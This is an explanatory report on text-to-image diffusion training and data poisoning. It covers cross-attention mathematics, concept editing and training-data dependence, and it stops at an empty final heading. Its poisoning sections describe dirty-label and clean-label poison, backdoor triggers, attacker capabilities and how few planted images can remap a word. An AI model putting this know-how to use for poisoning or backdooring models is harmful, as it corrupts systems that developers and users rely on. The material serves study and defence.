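# Why small changes in training data can alter what diffusion models generate, and what this means for data poisoning

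## Background: how text-to-image diffusion models are trained and what data poisoning is

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, is a neural network that generates an image from a written prompt. Developers train these models on captioned images, most of them gathered from the web. What a model generates for the word "dog" depends largely on the training images whose captions mentioned dogs. In data poisoning, someone exploits this dependence by adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves.

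Training sets for text-to-image diffusion models run to hundreds of millions of images or more, but a study of much smaller sets of poison images suggests that size may not protect a model. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that about a hundred poison images that looked correctly labelled changed what four models of the time generated for a common word. Those models trained on the poison images alongside 100,000 to a million clean ones, however, and large current models train on more than a billion. Judging whether the result carries over to these larger models requires knowing how training works.

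### One photograph through training

Each training pair for a text-to-image diffusion model consists of an image and its caption, such as a photograph of a dog running in snow and the words "a dog running in snow". *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that most later models adopted. In this design, a network called an image encoder first compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. In a typical case, reported in *FullFlow* (2026), the encoder of Stable Diffusion 3 turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into a latent of 16 by 32 by 32, or 16,384 numbers, which is a twelfth as many.

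Rombach and colleagues train the encoder beforehand, together with a decoder that turns latents back into pictures, and then keep the encoder fixed. The pair is meant to discard detail that people cannot perceive and keep the content. *FullFlow* ran the encoder once over its images, saved the latents to disk and did not load the encoder again during training. The part of the system that learns to generate images therefore sees only the latents, never the pictures themselves. If a picture looks like a dog to a person but has a latent close to that of a cat, the model will learn from it much as it would from a picture of a cat.

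A text encoder turns the caption into vectors (lists of numbers) that lie close together for related words. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a Microsoft image generator that uses an existing language model as its text encoder and leaves it unchanged. The vectors then enter the denoiser, the network that learns during training, through cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the image.

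Next comes the noise. The training program picks a random step $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$ and blends the latent with random numbers. The formula comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to pixels:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $z_t$ is the noisy one, and $\epsilon$ is a grid of the same shape filled with draws from a standard normal distribution. $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, on a schedule the developers fix in advance. Ho and colleagues set $T$ to 1,000. On their schedule, the image's weight, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, is almost 1 at the first step and below 0.01 at the last, when the dog is no longer recognisable.

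The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption vectors, and it outputs a guess at the noise. The loss measures how wrong the guess is:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

In this expression $y$ is the caption, $\tau$ is the text encoder and $\tau(y)$ stands for the caption vectors. The denoiser is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The double bars with the two small 2s mean: subtract the guess from the true noise, square each difference and add them all up. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs, noise draws and steps. After each small batch of pairs, the program shifts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. (Rombach and colleagues also trained the text encoder at this point.)

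*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) explains that many clean images could lie beneath the same noisy one, so the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each is. With a caption, the average covers only images that also fit the caption. Under heavy noise the latent carries little information, so the guess depends mostly on the caption. A poisoned example, such as a cat photograph captioned "dog", enters the average for "dog", where it competes with the other images captioned that way, a much smaller group than the whole training set. Unlike the ideal denoiser described here, a real one uses the same weights for every word, so errors for one word may affect others.

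Many newer models predict something slightly different from the noise. *Mage-Flow* and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) both describe networks that predict a velocity, meaning the difference between the clean latent and the noise, at points on a straight line between the two. The loss is still a squared error, and the argument about averages also applies. But Shan and colleagues poisoned models that predate this change, so their results do not directly test the argument for velocity prediction.

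### From noise to picture

Generation runs the process backwards. *A-STAR* (2023) describes the whole loop: encode the prompt, draw a latent of pure random noise, apply the denoiser $T$ times, and pass the result through the decoder to get an image. With a caption added, a single step in the version of Ho and colleagues looks like this:

$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\right)+\sigma_t\,\eta$$

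The program subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise $\eta$ of strength $\sigma_t$, except at the last step. The constants $\alpha_t$ come from the same schedule as before, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ through $\alpha_t$. Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 such steps per image. *Mage-Flow* reports 20 for its standard model and 4 for a faster version.

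Lai and colleagues point out that the early steps settle the picture's overall structure and the later ones add detail. At the start, the latent contains no dog, and only the prompt favours one subject over another. If training has tied the word "dog" to cats, the picture can therefore start to form a cat from the first step. The starting noise also differs from run to run, so experimenters generate many images for one prompt before they judge a model.

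### Three training settings

How much one planted image can matter depends on how many others train alongside it, and that number varies enormously.

Training from scratch begins with random weights. The *Mage-Flow* team filtered roughly 10 billion raw image-caption pairs down to about 1.3 billion. They trained on 1.2 billion at low resolution, then on cleaner subsets of 600 million and 300 million. Academic experiments are much smaller. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs, which took eight days on one high-end graphics processor, and *MiniDog* (2026) describes a model that starts from 26,000 photographs of 20 dog breeds.

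Continued training updates an already trained general model on newly collected image-text pairs. Developers do this because training from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of about $600,000 for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and they list versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 as continuations of earlier ones. In their experiments, they updated three existing models with 100,000 pairs each.

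Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to one narrow subject or style. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, taught models to draw one particular dog or backpack from 3 to 5 photographs, in about 1,000 update steps and five minutes. (The *Mage-Flow* team also calls its last stage fine-tuning, but that stage uses 150 million images and has little in common with this.)

| Setting | Example | Clean images | Share of 100 planted images |
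|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, current model | *Mage-Flow*, first stage | 1.2 billion | about 1 in 12 million |
| From scratch, experiment | Shan and colleagues | 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Continued training | Shan and colleagues | 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Ruiz and colleagues | 3–5 | many times the whole set |

These shares are only a rough guide to influence. In continued training, the model has already learned from hundreds of millions of earlier images, which weakens the effect of the new pairs. In fine-tuning, a thousand steps over at most five photographs means that each photograph is used at least 200 times. Ruiz and colleagues captioned their photographs with a rare made-up name plus the ordinary word, as in "a [name] dog", and found that with such repetition the model began to associate the plain word "dog" with the one dog in the photographs. To prevent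 this, they mixed in ordinary dog pictures that the model had generated before fine-tuning. So a handful of images can change what a model associates with a common word, even without an attacker, if the training set contains almost nothing else.

### Data poisoning and its varieties

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines poisoning attacks as attacks on the training stage of a machine-learning system. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. In another early example, an attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate email, and a spam filter that trains on it then blocks legitimate email. This report concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates only the training examples.

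The simplest way to poison an image generator is to add mislabelled pairs to its training data, which papers usually call "dirty-label" poison. The caption in such a pair visibly does not match the image. For example, an attacker might upload a photograph of a cat with the caption "a dog asleep on the sofa". The weakness of this method is that anyone who looks at the pair can spot the mistake, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that filters are likely to catch such pairs too.

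Clean-label poison avoids a visible mismatch between image and caption. For example, a photograph of a dog has the caption "a dog asleep on the sofa", but the attacker has changed the pixels slightly so that the image encoder's output resembles its output for a cat. Vassilev and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. An attacker who posts pictures online may well write the captions too, so in this setting the poison is "clean" if the image and caption appear to match when a person looks at them.

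A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to the 2017 paper BadNets, which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels so that a classifier learned to give the attacker's answer for any image containing the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses as the trigger in attacks on face recognition. In an image generator, the trigger could be an odd word in the prompt. For example, the model might generate an ordinary cup for "a cup of coffee" but put a certain company's logo on the cup when the prompt also contains the odd word.

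### What the attacker can do

The standard assumption is that the attacker has little power. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data, choosing both the images and the captions, and can experiment with an openly available image generator. The attacker cannot change the training code or the finished model. An ordinary internet user fits this description by posting pictures and waiting for a developer's software to collect them. *CBV* (2026) makes a similar assumption for backdoors in models that interpret images, where the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and knows nothing about the model that will be trained on it. Shan and colleagues note that several earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models required much more control, including the ability to alter the loss or the denoising steps.

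The main reason to expect such a weak attacker to fail was the number of poisoned images they seemed to need. Research on image classifiers had suggested that poison must make up more than 5% of the training data to plant a backdoor and 20% to cause general damage. Five per cent of a set of 600 million images is 30 million, far more than one person could post.

The assumption about captions seems less safe than it did in 2023. *Mage-Flow* used a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, to write new captions for the images it kept. Given the cat on the sofa, such a model would most likely write "cat", replacing the false caption before training began. Clean-label poison is more likely to survive this step, as long as the captioning model also describes the picture as a dog. *The Alignment Illusion* mentions another attack, in which the attacker poisons the captioning model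 itself so that it writes false captions.

### How experiments measure the damage

Poisoning papers most often report the attack success rate, the share of generated images that no longer show what the prompt asked for. To measure it, Shan and colleagues gave a poisoned model prompts such as "a photo of a dog", generated 1,000 images from different starting noise, and judged the images in two ways.

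One measure of an attack's success used CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in a shared space, so that the similarity of two vectors shows how well a picture fits a text. CLIP sorted each image into one of 91 objects or 30 styles, and the attack counted as successful if CLIP chose anything other than the prompted concept. This also happened with fewer than 8% of images from clean models, so a success rate of a few per cent is not evidence that the poisoning worked. The other measure used 185 people recruited online, who rated on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described the image. The two lowest ratings counted as success for the attacker. In the tests with mislabelled poison, success rates were generally higher when people rated the images than when CLIP classified them.

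CLIP similarity is also used to score how well an image matches its prompt. Scores fall in a narrow range, and small differences can be quite visible. Ruiz and colleagues report 0.305 for their method on Stable Diffusion and 0.255 for a rival. Human raters asked which method followed the prompt better chose the first 81% of the time and the second 12%.

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A standard image-recognition network converts every picture into a vector, and the score is the distance between the two clouds of vectors, computed from their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ (the subscripts mark real and generated images, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal):

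$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but the value depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for one model against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones, so FID values from different papers are often not comparable. The formula also doesn't include prompts, so a model that drew perfect cats for "dog" and perfect dogs for "cat" could still have an excellent FID. This makes FID useful for detecting general decline in a model, but nearly useless for detecting that a word now produces images of the wrong thing.

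LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images. It passes both through a recognition network and adds up the differences between their internal features, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Identical images score 0. In clean-label poisoning, a maximum LPIPS distance limits how much the attacker can change each image. Shan and colleagues kept their altered photographs within about 0.07 of the originals.

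## How a model learns which words go with which visual features

In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a caption influences the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. The weights of these layers determine which words affect each region of the noisy latent and what each word contributes there. To make "dog" produce cats, poisoning has to change these weights or others that have a similar effect.

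### Cross-attention step by step

The text encoder splits a caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one vector for each. A cross-attention layer then combines these vectors with the image features the denoiser has computed so far. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) describes this calculation for Google's Imagen model, and the calculation in Stable Diffusion works the same way.

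Let $h_i$ be the feature vector of region $i$ of the latent, and $c_j$ the vector of token $j$. The layer multiplies them by three matrices of learned weights:

$$q_i=W_q h_i,\qquad k_j=W_k c_j,\qquad v_j=W_v c_j$$

The region supplies the query $q_i$, and the token supplies the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$. The layer takes the dot product of each query with each key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights:

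$$M_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_l \exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d\big)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. For each region the weights $M_{ij}$ add up to 1, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose a region's scaled scores for "dog", "running" and "snow" are 3, 1 and 0. The weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so $o_i$ is mostly the value of "dog". The denoiser uses $o_i$ to update the region's features. It runs several of these calculations in parallel in each of many layers, at every step of generation.

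Roughly speaking, the keys determine where a word acts and the values determine what it adds there. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so a word's vector depends on the rest of the prompt. "Dog" gets a slightly different vector in "a black dog" than in "a white dog". In *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this mixing can distort the attention maps when the words in a prompt are correlated, causing whole objects to go missing from the picture. Slight changes in word order also altered the attention scores significantly.

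### How a training error changes the matrices

After each guess, the training program works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. For a cross-attention layer this gives a vector $g_i$ for each region, the direction in which a change in $o_i$ would raise the loss fastest. A plain update step of size $\gamma$ then changes the value matrix by

$$\Delta W_v=-\gamma\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\;g_i\,c_j^{\top}$$

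Each term ties the correction for one region to the vector of one token, in proportion to the weight $M_{ij}$. Take a photograph of a cat with the caption "a dog asleep on the sofa". Where the regions that show the cat give weight to "dog", their corrections push the value of "dog" towards features that would have helped to remove noise from a cat. The key matrix changes by

$$\Delta W_k=-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\big[g_i\cdot(v_j-o_i)\big]\;q_i\,c_j^{\top}$$

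The square bracket is negative when moving the output from the average $o_i$ towards token $j$'s value would have lowered the error. The step then moves the token's key towards the region's query, so similar regions give the token more weight next time. The query matrix and the rest of the denoiser also change. Practical training programs rescale their steps, so these formulas predict the direction of a change better than its size.

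### Why related words share what the model learns

The value matrix has no separate entry for each word. An update for "dog" therefore also changes the value of any word whose vector has something in common with that of "dog". If $c$ is the vector of "dog" and the update changes its value by $\Delta v$, the value of another word with vector $c'$ changes by

$$\Delta v'=\frac{c\cdot c'}{c\cdot c}\;\Delta v$$

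For vectors of equal length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. If "puppy" had a cosine of 0.8 with "dog", its value would shift 80% as much as the value for "dog". If "teapot" had a cosine of 0.1 with "dog", its value would shift only 10% as much. The same rule applies to the keys. This sharing is useful in ordinary training because the model can learn much of what a puppy looks like from captions that mention only dogs. It also offers a simple explanation for bleed-through, in which poisoning one concept damages related ones.

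Shan and colleagues counted two concepts as related if their CLIP text vectors were within a straight-line distance of 4.8, a threshold they took from measurements on synonyms. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same threshold. Its theoretical model of poisoning also assumes that concepts with nearby text vectors should correspond to images with nearby latents.

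In the training that Ding and colleagues studied, the text encoder stays fixed, so training cannot move "dog" and "wolf" apart in text space. It can separate them only by changing the matrices, using pairs that mention wolves. Those pairs produce corrections that pull the value of "wolf" back to where it was. A related word should therefore be affected less if the same training run includes many clean pairs that mention it.

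### What an ideal learner does with conflicting captions

Suppose that a share $p$ of the pairs with "dog" in the caption show cats, and the rest show dogs. An ideal learner, with unlimited capacity and training time, guesses the average noise, given the noisy latent and the caption. One might expect this to produce a blurry cross between a dog and a cat, but the average depends on the latent:

$$\epsilon^*(z_t)=(1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{dog}}(z_t)+w\,\epsilon_{\text{cat}}(z_t),\qquad w=\frac{p\;p_t(z_t\mid\text{cat})}{p\;p_t(z_t\mid\text{cat})+(1-p)\;p_t(z_t\mid\text{dog})}$$

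Here $\epsilon_{\text{dog}}$ is the best guess if the noisy latent came from a dog picture, and $\epsilon_{\text{cat}}$ is the best guess if it came from a cat picture. $p_t(z_t\mid\text{cat})$ measures how common this latent is among cat pictures with the same amount of noise. By Bayes' rule, $w$ is the probability that the latent came from a cat picture.

Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved the equivalent result for models that learn from class labels instead of captions, in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*. They illustrated it with a two-class toy example in which 20% of the labels are wrong. When there is a lot of diffusion noise, the two weights are close to 0.8 and 0.2 almost everywhere. As that noise decreases, the weights move towards 0 or 1.

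Shan and colleagues provide numbers for a realistic case. In the set of 1 million pairs on which they trained a model from scratch, each concept they attacked had an average of 2,260 clean pairs, and one of their attacks added 500 mislabelled ones. This gives

$$p=\frac{500}{500+2260}\approx 0.18$$

Generation starts with $w$ at about 0.18. Chance features of the starting noise then push the latent toward cat or dog. Once a cat picture is ten times as likely as a dog picture to produce the latent, $w$ reaches 0.69, and at a hundred times it reaches 0.96. From there the model is, in effect, removing noise from a cat. Over many runs, about 18% of the outputs are cats and 82% are dogs, as in the training data, and most are ordinary animals.

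Na and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. They gave a random wrong label to 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The overall FID rose only from 1.92 to 2.07, so the images as a whole remained about as realistic. But the FID within each class roughly tripled, from 10.23 to 30.45, because many images showed a different class from the one requested.

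For Shan and colleagues' attack, however, the calculation predicts far too low a success rate. CLIP misjudges up to 8% of a clean model's images, and allowing for this would raise the expected rate from 18% to about 25%. The measured rate was roughly three times as high. To match it, $p$ would have to be about 0.75, as if only about 170 of the 2,260 clean pairs counted.

There are several possible reasons. The 2,260 pairs include those for related words, so fewer of them mention the concept itself. Shan and colleagues also argue that the updates from clean data partly cancel out, because captions from the web are often cluttered and the photographs differ in composition. In the formula for $\Delta W_v$, a long caption spreads each correction over many tokens. The updates from planted pairs add up because the pairs all match the same word with the same kind of picture. Training also stops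 long before a real model reaches the ideal. Finally, most systems use guidance when they generate images, which exaggerates the difference between the guess with the caption and the guess without it. Even an ideal learner's outputs therefore need not match the training shares.

When a model is trained further on new data, the planted share of a concept's training pairs depends on whether the original data are counted. Shan and colleagues report that "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, so 100,000 new pairs would include about 100 that mention dogs. Adding 500 planted pairs would make them 83% of the new dog pairs. But the original training set held an average of 986,000 clean pairs for each attacked concept, and including those lowers the share to 0.05%. Which share better reflects the planted pairs' influence depends on how much the new pairs overwrite what the model learned from the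 old ones.

### Attention maps before and after poisoning

The weights $M_{ij}$ for one token form an image called an attention map, with one brightness value for each region. Researchers usually average this map over layers and generation steps. When Hertz and colleagues generated an image containing a bear and a bird, the maps for "bear" and "bird" were each brightest over the matching animal. The maps showed the layout of the picture from the early steps on.

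Hertz and colleagues also generated an image of a lemon cake, saved its attention maps, and reused them to generate other kinds of cake, taking the values from each new prompt. The new cakes kept the composition of the first. With the same starting noise but without the saved maps, the composition changed completely. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but kept the bicycle's maps through every step, the result was still a bicycle. So the maps can carry an object's shape as well as its position, and it is only approximately true that keys determine where things appear and values determine what appears.

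Shan and colleagues compared maps from Stable Diffusion 2 before and after training it on 200 of their clean-label poison images. After the training, the map for "hat" showed a banana instead of the outline of a hat, and the map for "handbag" showed a fork.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with a control. They fine-tuned three copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs each. One set was clean, one contained 200 pairs that tied "fish" to bicycles, and one contained 200 pairs that tied "bird" to chandeliers. Given the prompt "a photo of bird" and the same starting noise, the first two models each produced a bird and a bird-shaped map, while the third produced a chandelier and a chandelier-shaped map. Poisoning "fish" left "bird" intact, which suggests that the change to "bird" came from the pairs that mentioned it and not from a general disturbance to the model.

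These are a few examples, and the maps don't show which weights changed. If the poisoning had altered some other part of the denoiser so that "bird" produced a chandelier, the map for "bird" would probably still have highlighted the chandelier, since the picture contained little else.

### Remapping a word by editing two matrices

A more direct test is to change only the key and value matrices and see whether a word takes on a new meaning. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this without any training images, in under a minute. They choose a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each edited concept $c_i$ they pick a destination $c_i^*$, and the old matrix gives the value that the concept should now have, $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$. They then look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

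$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum moves the edited concepts to their new values, and the second keeps the others where they were. The problem has an exact solution:

$$W=W^{\text{old}}+\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}\big(v_i^*-W^{\text{old}}c_i\big)\,c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\,\in\,E\cup P}c\,c^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The same formula applies to keys and values. Gandikota and colleagues erase an artist's style by mapping the artist's name to the word "art". Mapping "dog" to "cat" would work the same way.

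An earlier method called TIME, which Gandikota and colleagues generalise, has no list of concepts to preserve. It only penalises large changes to the matrix, with a strength $\lambda$. For a single edited concept $c$ with new value $v^*$, its solution simplifies to

$$W=W^{\text{old}}+\frac{(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^{\top}}{\lambda+c\cdot c}$$

Multiplying this by another word's vector $c'$ shows that the other word shifts in proportion to $c\cdot c'$, just as it does after a training update. For example, Gandikota and colleagues say that an edit that makes the model draw doctors as women may also make it draw teachers as women. Their list of preserved concepts counteracts this, much as clean pairs for "wolf" do in training.

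The edits work well up to a point, but many separate changes to the same matrices eventually damage the whole model. Gandikota and colleagues erased between 1 and 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and then tested the model on ordinary prompts. The original model had a CLIP similarity between prompt and image (multiplied by 100) of 31.3 and an FID of 14.5. With 100 artists erased, these scores changed only slightly, to 30.1 and 15.1. With 500 erased, the similarity fell to 21.1 and the FID rose to 72.4.

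More recent methods still edit these matrices. *Empty SPACE* (2026) replaces one concept with another using matrices in which many entries are zero. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) bases its edit on the layers' outputs during generation, because the caption vectors describe only the layers' inputs.

Changing the key and value matrices is therefore enough to change what the model generates for a word. But poisoning can alter every weight in the denoiser, so it may not work mainly through these matrices.

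### Joint attention in newer models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers. Their denoiser is a diffusion transformer, which handles the image as a sequence of tokens, like text. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, introduced a version with separate weights for text and image in which information flows both ways. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, write the attention scores as four blocks, where $I$ stands for image and $T$ for text:

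$$QK^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}Q_IK_I^{\top} & Q_IK_T^{\top}\\ Q_TK_I^{\top} & Q_TK_T^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

In the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, these blocks cover 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens. The top right block pairs image queries with text keys, as cross-attention did, but the text now competes with the other image tokens for each region's attention weight. The bottom left block is new and lets the image change the text vectors.

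As a result, the vector for "dog" now changes from layer to layer. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) identifies this as a clear difference from the older design. The update formulas above still apply within a layer, but the vectors $c_j$ depend on the earlier layers and on the noisy image. Training could change the meaning of "dog" in the tenth layer by altering the ninth.

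According to *FreeFlux* (2025), FLUX's first 19 blocks of layers have separate matrices for text and image, but the remaining 38 use the same matrices for both, so a change to how those 38 blocks process "dog" also affects the image tokens. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a second route for the caption, in which CLIP condenses the whole prompt into one vector that adjusts the calculations inside every block without passing through attention as a token.

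Even so, much of the older account seems to carry over. Shin and colleagues found that the top right block plays a similar role to cross-attention. Its maps located objects more precisely than those of SDXL, an older design, though they were noisier in larger models. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) used FLUX's attention layers to outline objects in 4,276 real photographs more accurately than 11 other methods that need no extra training. Comparing the layers' outputs produced sharper maps than using the raw attention weights.

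Some layers do more than others to bring the text into the image. *Seg4Diff* (2025) identifies the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3 as one of those essential for this. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, tested this kind of claim by changing the text given to selected blocks. For example, they ran FLUX on the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert" but gave selected blocks the text vectors for "a character walking through a desert". Replacing the text in the most influential blocks removed copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. A word like "dog" therefore probably depends on more of the network than "Batman" does.

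Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, applied the edit of Gandikota and colleagues to both newer models, mapping each concept to an empty prompt. A vision-language model then judged whether the concept still appeared. The success rates need a baseline, because the judge also failed to find the concept in some images from the unedited models:

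| Model | Concepts | Concept not found before the edit | Concept not found after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Objects | 6% | 84% |
| FLUX | Objects | 5% | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Styles | 38% | 62% |
| FLUX | Styles | 68% | 67% |

The edit clearly works for objects, though recognition of the objects it was meant to leave alone fell from about 95% to 82%. The FLUX result for styles is uninformative because the judge missed the style just as often before the edit. Successful removal also doesn't prove that a concept is stored in the key and value matrices, since blocking a word anywhere along its path can make the object disappear. Kumar and colleagues' own method changes a different layer, between the text encoder and the rest of the model, and it removed objects from FLUX 93% of the time.

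The ideal-learner calculation depends only on the squared error, which joint-attention models still use, and not on the type of attention. The poisoned attention maps from Shan and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues do depend on the type of attention, and they come from Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.5, where the caption vectors stay fixed during generation. They therefore don't show whether poison in a joint-attention model would act mainly on the keys and values, on the changing text vectors, or through the condensed prompt vector.

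## How much a trained model depends on particular training images

Data poisoning can work only if a model's output depends on the images it trained on. But when training images are plentiful, the output seems to depend very little on which ones the developers collected. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* by training pairs of networks on sets of photographs with no image in common and comparing the pictures the networks generated.

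### Two networks with no training images in common

The photographs were celebrity faces from the CelebA collection, at 80 by 80 pixels and without captions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues first removed near-duplicates so that the same picture could not end up in both training sets. They then trained one denoiser on each of two non-overlapping sets and ran both from the same random noise. They repeated this for set sizes from 1 to 100,000 faces.

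With up to 100 faces per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set, so the two results were unrelated. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled anyone in either set. At that size, the networks also removed noise equally well from training faces and new ones.

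Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe this as model variance falling towards zero. Let $f_S(y)$ be the clean image that a denoiser trained on set $S$ predicts from a noisy image $y$. Let $\bar f(y)$ be the average of that prediction over many random training sets of the same size, and $f^*(y)$ the best possible prediction. The expected squared error then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\lVert f_S(y)-f^*(y)\rVert^2=\lVert\bar f(y)-f^*(y)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_S\lVert f_S(y)-\bar f(y)\rVert^2$$

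The first part is the squared bias, an error that the networks have in common whichever set they train on. The second is the model variance, which comes from the luck of the draw. Nobody knows $f^*$ for photographs, but measuring the variance doesn't require it, because for two independent sets

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f_{S_1}(y)-f_{S_2}(y)\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}_S\lVert f_S(y)-\bar f(y)\rVert^2$$

If the two networks agree, the variance must be small, but their agreement is no evidence about the bias. Suppose someone had poisoned the data before the split by drawing green moustaches on 5% of the faces. Each half would have contained about 5% moustaches, and the two networks would most likely have agreed about which patterns of noise turn into faces with green moustaches. With enough data, a model depends on the overall mix of images, which poisoning changes, and hardly at all on which individual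 images make it up.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues obtained the same basic result with photographs of bedrooms and with a second network design, in one case with only 20,000 images per set at 32 by 32 pixels. Larger pictures required more training images, but the number grew more slowly than the picture size. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes much of the agreement between models to Gaussian statistics, meaning the average image and the way pixels vary together. Two large random sets of faces have almost the same averages because chance differences between them shrink with the square root of the set size.

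Some individual pictures are exceptions. In one example from Kadkhodaie and colleagues, two networks, each trained on 100,000 faces, started out alike but diverged about halfway through generation and produced different faces. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two such networks started from points near clean photographs instead of pure noise, and their outputs diverged. Fine detail, which a model produces when little noise is left, may therefore depend more on the particular training images than the general layout does.

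For two runs to have "the same noise", they must also share the fresh noise that many generation procedures inject at every step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) used the same kind of network, also trained on 100,000 CelebA faces, and compared pictures by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.91 when two runs had the same injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. Changing only the starting noise made little difference (0.89 instead of 0.93). The comparison between networks is still valid, because it only requires that both receive the same noise throughout. In the smaller bedroom experiment, the procedure added no noise along the way, and the two networks still agreed.

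Models trained on faces without captions are very different from text-to-image models. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) studied a somewhat closer case in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. One of their three collections was MS-COCO, which consists of everyday photographs with captions, here reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They removed up to 40% of the training data at random, trained a new model from scratch, and gave the old and new models the same seed, the number that determines all the random noise. The two models generated very similar pictures. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found that with a large enough training set, the probability of generating a given picture stayed almost constant, whichever random half of the data they removed.

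### Copies of single training pictures

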